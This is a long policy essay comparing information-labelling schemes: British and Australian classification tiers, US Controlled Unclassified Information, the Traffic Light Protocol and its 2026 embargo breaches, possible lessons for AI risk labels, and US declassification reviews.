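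In practice, a British official may see four kinds of page: unmarked, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET and TOP SECRET. That is still simpler than six, but an unmarked page is ambiguous, since its author may have judged it routine or forgotten to mark it. Officials also lost the middle of the scale, so someone with a paper that would once have been CONFIDENTIAL has to move it up to SECRET, with all the precautions that requires, or down into the same tier as routine correspondence. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE makes the downward move easier to accept.

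The government revised the policy in June 2023, keeping the three tiers, and gave departments and their suppliers a year to adjust. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the revision added guidance on working from home and on when to use the extra markings, including "-SENSITIVE". It also updated the guidance on aggregation, where a collection of information may be more sensitive than any single item in it. HM Government's *PPN 012* (2025), a notice to public buyers, attributes the revision to gaps in the earlier policy and to changes in working practices since 2013.

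After nine years, the government kept the boundaries between tiers and wrote more rules for distinctions inside them. This suggests that a sub-label needs a definition as much as a tier does, because people can also disagree about where it applies. It doesn't prove that officials had misused OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

Besides OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* lists four standard kinds of extra marking: handling instructions, descriptors, prefixes and national caveats, which can restrict information by nationality. If each kind could be either present or absent on any tier, three tiers would produce 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations. The real number of different rules is surely smaller, because some markings only describe the subject and some combinations make no sense. Still, an optional marking can double the number of combinations, while a new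 tier on its own adds only one.

It is unknown whether the 2014 reform reduced mistakes. The government does not appear to have published a comparison of wrong labels before and after it. Researchers could still make one by asking some officials to label a few hundred old files under the old rules and others to label the same files under the new ones, then comparing how well the officials in each group agreed. They should also record how each official would store and share each file, since two people who both choose OFFICIAL may handle it differently.

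Australia's experience doesn't settle the question either, because no audit comparing wrong labels under its older and newer markings seems to be available. Australia has a nearly identical sub-label, OFFICIAL: Sensitive. When the Australian Government amended its rules on that label in 2023, it renamed "OFFICIAL systems" as "OFFICIAL: Sensitive systems". It apparently left the handling requirements alone and still did not require staff to hold security clearances, since ordinary employment screening was enough. Two countries with a broad OFFICIAL tier have thus both needed a formal way to divide it.

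### One American label with many categories inside

US agencies hold a lot of unclassified information that they can't simply release, such as Social Security numbers or details of weaknesses in a power grid. For decades each agency protected it in its own way, under labels such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only". The Information Security Oversight Office blames this patchwork for inconsistent protection, needlessly strict limits on sharing, and obstacles to sharing that the rules allowed.

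In 2010 Obama ordered agencies to replace these labels with one, Controlled Unclassified Information, or CUI. Information qualifies only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it or limit who receives it. This criterion is easier to check than "serious damage", at least for someone who knows the relevant law.

The single label covers many categories. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, counts 126 of them in 20 groups. These aren't tiers, because nobody ranks them, and many share the same rules. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* divides them into "CUI Basic" categories, which all have identical controls, and "CUI Specified" categories, whose controls can differ from the Basic ones and from each other.

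Someone who holds a CUI Basic document therefore doesn't need to know its category to protect it properly. In the examples that the University of Texas at El Paso gives its researchers, "CUI//PHYS" marks physical security information, which is Basic. "CUI//SP-EXPT" marks export-controlled information, and the "SP" means that special rules apply. Some categories, including student records and health information, can be either Basic or Specified, so knowing a document's subject isn't always enough to know how to handle it.

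The programme's managers have tried to stop the scheme from growing more complicated. In 2018 the National Archives abolished subcategories and clarified that the 20 or so groups only organise the list. ISOO also set out to reduce the number of categories, starting with those for privacy. This shortens the list, but merging two Basic categories doesn't change how people handle either one. Merging two Specified categories would simplify the work only if someone also changed the underlying laws to require the same controls for both.

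A more useful provision limits informal tiers. An agency that thinks the Basic protections for computer systems are too weak may strengthen them internally. But it can't demand more than the standard controls when it sends CUI Basic outside the agency, unless it has an agreement with the recipient (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Without that limit, each agency could gradually rebuild its old system under the new name.

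### Ten years late

The order came in November 2010, and the detailed regulation followed in September 2016. Agencies then had until the end of 2020 to issue their own policies and another year to put the protections in place. The Information Security Oversight Office asked 82 departments and agencies how far they had got by 30 September 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024.

| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
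|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | End of 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical protection | End of 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Protection of computer systems | End of 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The agencies reported these results themselves, and the percentages count the Marine Mammal Commission the same as the Department of Defense. Eleven of the 15 cabinet departments had a finished policy, including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, so the share of documents covered was probably well above half. But some important agencies had not finished. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, expected to finish its policy at the end of 2029, nineteen years after the order. Even the National Archives, which runs the programme, did not expect to finish its own until January 2026.

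ISOO gives two reasons for the delay. The pandemic closed offices just as the policies were due. Then in June 2022 the National Security Council began to consider revising or replacing the 2010 order, and many agencies slowed down or stopped to wait for new rules, which never came. Waiting made sense for each agency, because new rules could have meant training thousands of employees twice.

An unfinished simplification can be worse than none. Until every agency has switched, anyone who receives documents from several agencies has to understand the new label as well as the old ones, so the number of labels in use rises before it falls. If the transition takes two decades, many officials will work with both for most of their careers. The simple model of boundaries leaves out this drawback of merging tiers.

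In September 2026, ISOO revised its guidance on carrying out the programme, citing more sophisticated cyberattacks and foreign spying (ISOO 2026). A companion notice changed the rules for waivers. The law firm Clark Hill reads the two notices as requiring agencies to give contractors clearer and fuller instructions, covering 12 categories of guidance, and to document their waivers better under closer ISOO oversight.

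Much of this information sits on contractors' computers, and most civilian agencies still lack a common contract rule for it. The procurement regulators proposed one in January 2025 and a revised version on 23 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) confirms that the rule is meant partly to carry out the 2010 order. In October, procurement lawyers told Starks that the final version could come by the end of the year but might take until the end of Donald Trump's term (*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, 2026).

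The proposal's best feature is a standard form. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the agency would have to state on the form, for each contract, whether the contractor is expected to handle CUI, which information is involved and who must mark it. An industry source told Starks that many contractors currently don't know exactly what counts as CUI "despite their best efforts", and that agencies don't always mark it. A completed form would help contractors more than a shorter list of categories because, like a good classification guide, it would let them look up the answer instead of making a legal judgment.

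The proposal favors caution when the agency makes a mistake. A contractor with reason to believe that information is unmarked or wrongly marked CUI would have 72 hours to notify the agency, and would have to protect the information as CUI until the agency decided. Companies that fall short on security could also face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A company that protected too much would face no comparable penalty. Contractors would therefore have the same incentive to overprotect as the official deciding whether to stamp a document Secret, although the extra protection would cost the contractor something.

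EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wants the form to state that contractors need not determine whether unmarked information is CUI. It points out that officials have made mistakes in marking, and asks for consistent categories on the form. Such a statement would protect universities from having to guess, but contractors, who are best placed to notice an agency's omission, could then miss it. A reasonable compromise would be to let contractors report doubtful cases without making them liable for the ones they miss.

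In July 2026 the Defense Department indefinitely paused a requirement for outside assessors to confirm that contractors handling its CUI met the security standards, which had been due to start in November. For now the contractors assess themselves, the National Law Review reports. A single label is supposed to mean the same protection everywhere, but without independent checks the government will find it hard to know whether it does.

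### Is the Confidential tier unused?

Confidential, the lowest tier of classified information, is a candidate for removal. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had given 1,661 officials the authority to classify information originally. Of these, 694 held it at the Top Secret level, 963 at the Secret level and only four at the Confidential level. These figures count officials rather than classification decisions, so they don't show whether the Confidential tier is nearly unused.

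Under Obama's order, an official who may classify at one level may also classify at any lower level, so all 1,661 could mark a document Confidential. The four officials listed at that level are the ones who can't classify any higher, so their number is a poor guide to how many officials use it.

Nearly all classification labels are copied from existing guides or documents, which people can do without original classification authority. One Confidential entry in a widely used guide could put that label on thousands of documents a year, no matter who wrote the guide.

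Officials with original classification authority don't always use it. At one agency ISOO found several who had made no classification decision in over a decade, and at another, four who had made none in nearly 15 years. ISOO thinks many of the current holders don't need the authority. The number of holders has fallen by about 30 percent from 2,362 in fiscal year 2011, which was then the lowest on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But cutting the number of original classifiers doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reported that original decisions fell by 27 percent in fiscal year 2016 while derivative ones rose by 5 percent.

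ISOO would need a count of new documents at each level, or at least a random sample of them, to find out whether Confidential is little used. Even a very low count would not by itself justify abolishing the tier, because removing a tier that hardly anyone uses would prevent few disputes. If the tier is widely used, abolishing it will probably lead officials who fear blame for a leak to classify its documents as Secret. A reformer could reduce that risk by making "unclassified" the default for former Confidential information and requiring officials to give a written reason for choosing Secret.

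### Counting rules instead of names

A better measure of a scheme's complexity is the number of distinct sets of rules a person may have to apply. Labels that require the same behaviour count as one, and a label counts as several if the right behaviour under it depends on some further fact. By this measure, all the CUI Basic categories count as one, while Britain's OFFICIAL counts as at least two.

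The EU's AI Act has four levels of risk for AI systems but nine sets of rules in total. A system may be banned, free of new duties, or subject only to disclosure duties. A high-risk system may or may not have disclosure duties as well, and the same is true of a system whose provider has claimed an exemption and registered the system. That makes seven sets of rules, and general-purpose models have two more. No company has to choose among all nine, and the maker of a spam filter may only ever need to consider one. Lawmakers who want fewer mistakes should therefore look at how many sets of rules could plausibly apply to the same product, and how hard it is to tell which one does.

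The US government's rules for its own AI have only two tiers, high-impact uses and everything else. The risk is that agencies will invent more. Staff might begin to call some uses "nearly high-impact" and give them a lighter version of the required tests. This could improve safety, since the rules would otherwise require no special testing for those uses. But it could also make it easier for an agency to misclassify uses that belong in the high-impact tier.

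Overseers can look for such sub-labels in inventories, form templates and file names, then check whether people treat the marked cases differently. If they don't, the overseer can drop the sub-label. If they do, the sub-label needs a written criterion and rules that outsiders can read. Britain did roughly this for "-SENSITIVE" in 2023, as did the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme for sharing information about security threats, when it added AMBER+STRICT.

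## What does the Traffic Light Protocol do differently?

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that people put on warnings about cyberattacks to control who else may see them. A bank that discovers an attack may want to warn a rival bank, a software company abroad and a government agency. These organisations are run separately and often fall under different laws, so nobody can order them all to follow the same secrecy rules.

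Kopriva (2022) explains in *TLP 2.0 is here* that security teams classify information by different and sometimes incompatible standards, which slows sharing. Government markings also work poorly across organizations. Sophos' *Traffic Light Protocol for cybersecurity responders gets a revamp* gives the hypothetical example of a United Nations document marked "UN - CLASSIFIED", which a hurried reader might take for "UNCLASSIFIED".

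Without agreed labels, someone who receives a warning has to ask the sender before passing it to each new colleague. *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) says the protocol was originally meant to save that time by having the sender state in advance who may see the warning. In APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018), Thomas Millar, then co-chair of the group that maintains the protocol, contrasted it with secrecy markings, which he called "relatively useless" for encouraging people to share.

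Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre created the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Other groups then adapted it. For example, Stikvoort (2009) rewrote it in *ISTLP* for a network of European response teams. In 2015 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association that now has over 834 member teams in 113 countries, took on standardising it. FIRST drafted common definitions in 2016 and issued version 2.0 in August 2022, after consulting more than 50 specialists over three years.

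### Who may receive each label

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* calls the person or organisation that shares the information the "source". The source chooses the label.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting | Nobody can act on the information without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
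| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the source wants to leave out clients |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Others must help to act on it, but wider sharing carries risk |
| GREEN | Peers and partners in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | It would make the wider community more aware |
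| CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

Under the protocol, "clients" are only the people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. A national cybersecurity agency's clients include everyone it serves, so an AMBER warning sent to the agency can be shared widely. A "community" is a group with common goals and informal trust. If the source doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cybersecurity.

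A source can add restrictions to a label, and recipients must obey them. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. FIRST counts four labels because it treats AMBER+STRICT as a form of AMBER, but recipients have five different instructions to learn.

### One warning from a bank

Suppose a bank discovers that attackers have stolen records through a flaw in a file-transfer program. It joins a call with other members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's group for sharing security warnings, and names the employee whose account the attackers used. It labels that detail RED, which means the people on the call may not repeat it, even to colleagues at their own banks.

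That afternoon the bank sends the group a written warning marked AMBER, which lists the internet addresses the attackers used but doesn't mention the employee. A second bank receives the warning and wants to tell the program's maker.

Under FIRST's definition of AMBER, it can't do so without asking, because the software company is its supplier, not its client. Under FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, it can if the supplier has a contractual duty of confidentiality and needs the information to reduce the risk to the bank. The two texts also differ about a small lender that pays the second bank to run its security. FIRST lets the bank warn this client, but FS-ISAC's AMBER rule doesn't, because it covers only staff and service providers.

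The first bank can avoid the problem because the labels don't bind the source. It can call the software company, or add a line to the warning that permits others to do so. Once the company has a fix, the bank might issue a GREEN version for other firms that use the program. Those firms could discuss it among themselves but not post it on a public website. After most of them have installed the fix, the bank could publish a CLEAR version for everyone. FS-ISAC would call this version WHITE, which was FIRST's name for the label until 2022.

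### Instructions and levels of harm

A secrecy level such as Secret expresses how much damage a leak would cause, and the reader has to look elsewhere for the handling rules. A TLP label is an instruction about what the recipient may do. To share the list of addresses, the second bank's staff only need to know whether a colleague works for the bank and needs the list, not how dangerous it is. Two people are more likely to agree about that than about whether a leak would cause "serious damage".

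The source still has to weigh the risk to privacy, reputation and operations when choosing a colour, and two banks might choose different colours for the same warning. The protocol therefore makes it easier for recipients to apply a label consistently, but does not necessarily help sources to choose one consistently. However, a source's choice needs less checking than an official's, because the source is entitled to decide who it confides in. A bank that marks a harmless warning AMBER has only been unhelpful, whereas an official who marks a harmless page Secret has made a false claim about damage.

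Some vagueness also remains for recipients. "Need to know" calls for judgement, and so does the edge of a community.

The labels are simple partly because they leave a lot out. A source doesn't have to give a reason for choosing a label, so a recipient can't tell whether AMBER protects an investigation or only the source's reputation. The labels have no expiry date, so a warning could stay AMBER after the company that issued it has closed and nobody is left to lift the restriction. FIRST also excludes encryption, storage and licensing from the protocol.

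The protocol also sets no penalty for ignoring a label, and the software distributor Version 2 Digital (2022) points out that it has no legal weight. A group can add some enforcement by writing the labels into its membership rules, as FS-ISAC has done. Software can also enforce limits on sharing. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) describes the sharing levels built into MISP, a widely used platform for exchanging threat information. A user can keep an entry inside one organisation, share it with the local community or directly connected communities, or name a custom group. The software then controls where the entry goes, although it can't stop a reader from copying the text into an email.

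### What has gone wrong

Millar reported in 2018 that most criticism of the protocol was about the ambiguity of AMBER. The framework by MacDonald and colleagues, for example, defines AMBER as letting recipients share information with clients and customers who need to protect themselves, but a later table limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation and, in some cases, the organisation under attack. Which rule applies determines whether a company that monitors security for hundreds of clients may warn any of them.

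In 2022 FIRST settled the question by including clients in AMBER by default and adding AMBER+STRICT for sources who want to exclude them. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) tells US agencies that the stricter label bars any sharing with outside parties. But under FIRST's rules, an "organisation" can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing group. A careful source would therefore specify whether a group that receives an AMBER+STRICT warning may send it to every member or show it only to its own staff.

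A new version also takes time to replace the old one. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adopted version 2.0 in November 2022 but planned to keep its automated sharing system on version 1.0 until October 2024 (CISA, 2022), so for almost two years it would run one version with AMBER+STRICT and one without it. FIRST considers only its own labels valid, but it can't make anyone else use them, and many response teams preferred their own slightly different definitions, according to Millar.

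Sources can be too cautious as well. CI-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023), from an Australian group for critical infrastructure, makes AMBER the default. This protects a sender who forgets to choose a label, but it also restricts warnings whose label nobody has considered. Version 2 Digital quotes a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that tagging everything RED is easy and "also useless", since most recipients then can't act. ENISA adds that sources who over-tag soon lose the community's trust.

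That loss of trust gives sources, unlike most secrecy officials, a reason to avoid overly strict labels, though it may be a weak one. A bank that has already been attacked gains little when other banks protect themselves and could suffer badly from a leak, so its own interests probably still favour the stricter colour.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how often sharing communities use each colour. The closest study is *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022), which examined 39,639 entries in a large MISP community. Ten of the community's 1,908 organisations contributed two-thirds of the entries, and about 75 percent of the organisations shared nothing with the whole community. Some of these may have shared privately, which the data would not show, and others may have had nothing to report. A group could learn more by recording each request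 to share a warning more widely. If sources nearly always agree to these requests, their labels are probably too strict.

### Broken embargoes in 2026

Breaches are easier to find. In October 2026 several companies knew about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and had agreed to stay silent until a fix was ready. Such an embargo is an agreement about timing, not a TLP colour, but it also relies on people complying voluntarily.

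The embargo failed in several ways within about a day. A forum user posted the flaws' reference numbers after a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Moussouris (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that one of the firms that had found the flaws then posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a software distributor, shipped the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.

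The forum user would have benefited most from a label. FIRST requires the label to appear directly before the information in a message, and in the header and footer of every page of a document, so that the restriction stays with the text. The label can still get lost when someone repeats the information in conversation.

Chainguard knew about the restriction but disagreed with the PHP Foundation about when it ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company follows embargoes unless attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. A written end condition, which TLP doesn't require, could have settled whether attacks would lift the embargo, though the two sides might still have argued about whether attacks had begun.

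The known consequences for Chainguard were a public rebuke and an apology, in which Lorenc stood by the decision but regretted the extra stress on PHP's maintainers. In November another company published details of a different flaw about six hours early. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026), who works for a security firm that had kept to the embargo, blamed the race for publicity and warned that people remember "who can't be trusted". Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* similarly criticizes firms that scramble to publish first. Lost trust is a real penalty in a small group whose members will need each other's warnings in future. It matters less to a company that values a day of attention more than that trust, or to a stranger on a forum.

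AI has also made it harder to limit what a leak reveals. Lorenc told a reporter that his team heard only that a PHP flaw was coming, and used an advanced AI model to find the same flaws that night. A source may now need to restrict news of a warning as tightly as its details.

### Does more precision help?

FIRST also has a more detailed scheme, the Information Exchange Policy (IEP). Under version 2.0 (2019), a source must answer six questions about each piece of information.

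| Type of rule | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | Must recipients encrypt it when they pass it on? | Must; may |
| Action | How may recipients act on it? | Not at all; only after asking; inside their own networks; outside them, if the attackers can't see; in any way |
| Action | May recipients notify those affected? | May; must not |
| Sharing | Who else may receive it? | RED; AMBER; GREEN; WHITE |
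| Sharing | May recipients name the source? | May; must; must not |
| Licensing | May recipients resell it unchanged? | May; must not |

These answers allow 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 combinations, compared with TLP's five instructions. Some combinations have the same effect. For instance, a ban on notifying those affected changes nothing if the information is WHITE, because anyone may receive it.

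The extra questions cover details that a TLP label leaves out. For example, an AMBER label doesn't specify whether a bank may investigate by connecting to the attackers' server, which could alert them. The policy can specify this. It can also include an end date, and a policy without one applies indefinitely. Like TLP, the policy isn't a legal agreement.

No adoption figures seem to exist, so it is hard to tell whether this precision reduced the policy's use. In 2019, MacDonald and colleagues themselves called TLP the most commonly used method. A year earlier, Millar had warned that early adopters of the policy would find few other teams ready for it. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy (IEP)* explains that version 2.0 came with ready-made policy files, one for each TLP colour, which many organisations could share. This suggests that writing policies was a burden, but a source who relies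 on the shared files is again choosing a colour, as under TLP.

But TLP also came out well over a decade before the newer policy, and people can use it in a phone call. The newer policy works best when software reads it, because a program can check six answers instantly, which makes the precision less of a burden. Many teams may have lacked that software.

More rules create more chances for contradiction. In the 2019 framework, one heading covers RED information whose recipients may notify those affected. It limits the information to the original recipient and the affected organisation, but the text underneath also lets the recipient tell colleagues. That text repeats the AMBER rule word for word, so it is probably a copying error, but software that followed it would leak RED information.

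### What AI rules could borrow

Organisations already use TLP to share information about AI. Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes for More Information Sharing* (2025) reports that a playbook from the US cybersecurity agency recommends TLP for information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Labelling AI systems in the same way would be a bigger step.

The most useful feature to copy is a label that names permitted actions. A recruiter using a program that reads job applications learns little from the label "medium risk", but can check the program against "May sort applications by date; may not rank applicants". Traffic-light lists of permitted AI uses already work this way. Whoever writes the label still has to judge the harm, so a law would need a harm criterion for assigning its labels.

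TLP recipients can also ask the source when a label is unclear or too strict. An AI label could name the office that assigned it, so users know whom to ask. That office should publish its answers, because private permissions would soon produce different rules for different people. Answering questions would be harder for a supplier with thousands of customers than for a bank that shares a few warnings a month.

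The conflict between FIRST and FS-ISAC over AMBER shows that a single published text also matters. European and Californian law already define "high-risk" differently. A label that named the relevant law and its version would at least let a buyer find the right definition.

The labeller's motives carry over to AI policies much less well. A bank that marks a warning AMBER wants recipients to obey, because it will suffer if they don't, and it can stop sharing with anyone who ignores the label. A company that classifies its own AI system may prefer the label with the fewest requirements. The people harmed by a wrong label, such as rejected job applicants, usually don't choose it and have no warnings to withhold in return. TLP can rely on lost trust as its main penalty because the source and the recipient need each other, but an AI rule that did the same would leave those applicants unprotected.

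## Which secrecy reforms removed labels that no longer fitted?

A Traffic Light Protocol label can stay in force long after the attack that prompted it, and secrecy labels have the same weakness on a far larger scale. Goitein and Shapiro recount that in 2010, almost two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Defense Department refused to release papers about "Poodle Blanket", a programme that planned for a conflict with the Soviets over West Berlin.

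Since 1995 the US government has tried four ways to remove outdated labels. The Energy Department reviewed its list of secret subjects, and later all agencies had to review their classification guides. Agencies are also supposed to meet a deadline for opening most files after 25 years. Members of the public can ask for a particular document and appeal if an agency refuses.

### Why labels outlast their reasons

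If an official decides that a Secret paragraph is harmless, the documents that quoted it keep their labels until someone finds and reviews them. Classification guides also keep old labels in use. The guides often stay the same even after threats change, or after leaks or official releases make facts public, according to FAS's *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"*. As long as a guide lists a fact as Secret, employees will keep putting that label on new documents.

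Removing a label also takes more work than leaving it in place. ISOO put the cost of the whole classification system at $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017, but an office that keeps one old file Secret will barely notice its share. An official who wants to release the file has to read it first, and may be blamed if it turns out to be sensitive.

Agencies also tend to review their own labels. As a rule, only the agency that created classified information can declassify it. An employee who thinks a label is wrong must take the challenge to an official with authority over the information, and that official may have chosen the label.

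### The Energy Department's review of 1995

Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, had her department reconsider what it classified. The reviewers examined categories of information rather than individual documents. If a classification guide lists the yield of a 1950s bomb test as Secret, for example, deleting that entry stops everyone who uses the guide from applying the label again. It also gives reviewers a reason to release the old documents, although someone still has to go through them.

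The reviewers' guiding principle was that secrecy must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security" (quoted in Aftergood, 2008, *If in Doubt, Classify*). A classifier therefore couldn't defend an entry just by saying it had always been there. The department invited public comments at the beginning and end of the review.

After a year, the reviewers recommended releasing hundreds of categories, and the department released most of them. FAS's *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009) mentions only "dozens" of eliminated categories, so the exact number is unclear, but even dozens is a lot for one department in one year.

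The department could not release everything it wanted to, because the Defense Department blocked some proposals, including one to disclose where the United States had once kept nuclear weapons. The review also took place under unusually good conditions. The Cold War had just ended, so there were probably many outdated secrets to find, and the secretary backed the review.

### Three rounds of guide reviews

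Obama's 2009 order extended the idea to the whole government by requiring agencies to review their classification guides at least every five years. The first round began badly. FAS's *A Bumpy Start for Fundamental Classification Review* surveyed dozens of agencies and found that some had not started. The military's European Command had already finished and found "no inefficiencies" that would justify a change. Pacific Command had no records of the review because it thought the requirement applied only to the Energy Department.

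By 2012, however, agencies had cancelled or merged 869 of 3,103 guides. Two more rounds followed.

| Round completed | Guides before | Guides after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,103 | About 2,234 | 28% |
| 2017 | 2,865 | 2,154 | 25% |
| 2022 | 2,460 | 2,116 | 14% |

The "after" figure for 2012 assumes that all 869 guides disappeared. The other figures come from ISOO and its *2022 Annual Report to the President* (2023).

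The number of guides rose between rounds, by about 630 before the second and 306 before the third. Agencies removed some 1,900 guides but ended with only 987 fewer than they started with. Some of this growth may come from changes in how agencies count, and some is legitimate, because a new weapon or satellite needs a new guide. Even so, a single review would have had a much smaller lasting effect than the 2012 figure suggests.

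The number of guides is also a poor measure of secrecy. If an agency merges two guides and keeps every entry, its employees will apply the same labels as before. *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions in Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that ISOO's director asked agencies in the first round how much information was no longer classified as a result, but most did not answer. The Department of Homeland Security, one of the few that did, reported that 157 subtopics no longer needed classification.

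According to FAS, most of the guides that agencies cancelled in the second round covered programmes that had ended or technologies no longer in use, so few people would have been classifying anything under them. The Navy cut its guides from 936 to 421, which would account for nearly three-quarters of the government's reduction that year. Some changes mattered more, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cutting from 95 to 15 the number of its decisions to withhold information from foreigners.

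In the third round, the Defense Department cut its guides by 15 percent, according to its *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022). State Department official Eric Stein reported to ISOO that his department had neither added nor deleted any major category of secret information (Stein 2022).

It is hard to tell whether the reviews led to fewer new secrets. Agencies reported record-low numbers of original classification decisions from 2014 to 2016, after the first round of reviews, but the number rose by 49 percent in fiscal year 2017, when they finished the second round. A retired intelligence official also told FAS that the figures were hopelessly inaccurate.

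The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, used the process to improve its guides, merging them all into one. For each item, the new guide explains why the information needs protection, what damage a leak could do and how to write about the subject without revealing anything secret. The writing advice is especially useful because it helps employees produce documents that don't need a secrecy label.

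Aftergood blames the modest results partly on a lack of outside input. ISOO had told agencies to seek the "broadest possible range of perspectives", but most consulted nobody outside the agency in the first round, and none seems to have asked the public. He contrasts this with the Energy Department's review.

The comparison supports him only weakly, because the two reviews differed in other ways. The Energy Department again had the most ambitious plan in the government-wide round. Its working groups were to examine more than 2,500 topics, including any that classifiers seemed to apply inconsistently, and to consider accepting more risk. This suggests that both the public comments and the department's own attitude mattered.

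### The 25-year deadline

Clinton's 1995 order tried to make declassification the default. When records of historical value turned 25, they were to lose their classification "whether or not the records have been reviewed", apart from some exempt categories. Agencies had five years to deal with the old records they already held. If they did nothing, those records would lose their classification, so delay would have led to openness instead of continued secrecy.

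Agencies were reluctant to release records they hadn't checked. In 1998 Congress also required agencies to review records page by page for nuclear weapons information, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any. Later presidents repeatedly extended the deadline. By 2011 the National Archives had more than 400 million pages of classified records over 25 years old.

The current order lets agencies exempt 25-year-old information from automatic declassification in nine categories, such as information that would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. After 50 years, the exemptions mainly protect human intelligence sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies need an interagency panel's approval to keep anything secret for more than 75 years.

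Referrals cause further delay. If a State Department paper includes information from the CIA and the Pentagon, both must review it before release. Suppose three agencies each approve 80 percent of the papers they see and decide independently. All three will approve only 51 percent (0.8³) of the papers, so almost half will stay at least partly secret.

In fiscal year 2017, agencies reviewed 83 million pages under the 25-year rule and declassified 55 percent. The figures for fiscal year 2022 were much larger.

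| Outcome in fiscal year 2022 | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 78.2 million | 18% |
| Declassified in part | 1.5 million | Under 1% |
| Exempted | 128.8 million | 30% |
| Neither declassified nor exempted | 229.4 million | 52% |

ISOO does not explain the last group, though some of these pages were probably waiting for another agency. Agencies decided on the remaining pages and released 38 percent of them in full or in part.

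Agencies reported the equivalent of 389 full-time employees working on automatic declassification that year. At 2,000 hours each, they had about six seconds per page, or 13 if they spent no time on the undecided pages. The staff count may leave out contractors, but these times show why nobody can review this much paper with care.

Many reviewers save time with a pass-fail method. If a 20-page report contains one sensitive sentence, the whole report fails and stays secret. A reviewer who blacked out the sentence could release the rest, but would have to read all 20 pages.

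Declassification reviewers mostly follow their instructions. ISOO assessed the declassification programmes of NASA, the Justice Department and the FBI in fiscal year 2017 and gave all three high scores. It concluded that their low release rates probably came from reviewers correctly following "overly risk-averse" guidance. Training reviewers better would therefore lead to few extra releases, because the guidance they follow is too cautious.

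In 2023 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, recommended ending the automatic system because it could not keep up with paper records, let alone digital ones. The system remains in place. In summer 2026, ISOO (2026) issued an updated list of the exemptions and new guidance on which historical information reviewers should refer to the State Department. Fewer needless referrals would help but would not make the guidance less cautious.

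By June 2024, the State Department had also used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Software could relieve the shortage of reviewers, but if it follows the same instructions they do, it will withhold the same information more quickly.

Records from September 2001 will reach the 25-year mark at the end of December 2026. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asks for priority release of the 9/11 Commission's interviews and its summary of intelligence warnings about al-Qaeda. The Commission had wanted these records made public.

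### Asking for a particular document

Under mandatory declassification review, anyone can ask an agency to review a specific classified document if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it. If the agency refuses to declassify it, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which only the President can overrule.

Agencies received 75,581 requests between fiscal years 1996 and 2010. After the first review, only 8 percent of the pages stayed entirely secret. In internal appeals in 2010, agencies released 61 percent of the pages at least in part. The panel released 68 percent.

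Requesters choose documents that they know exist and expect to get, and these are often old, so the 8 percent figure doesn't mean that 92 percent of all secrets are needless. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 secret files, 300 no longer need protection. If a historian who knows the subject asks for 25 files and gets 23, the success rate is 92 percent, although only 30 percent of the archive is releasable and 277 releasable files are still secret.

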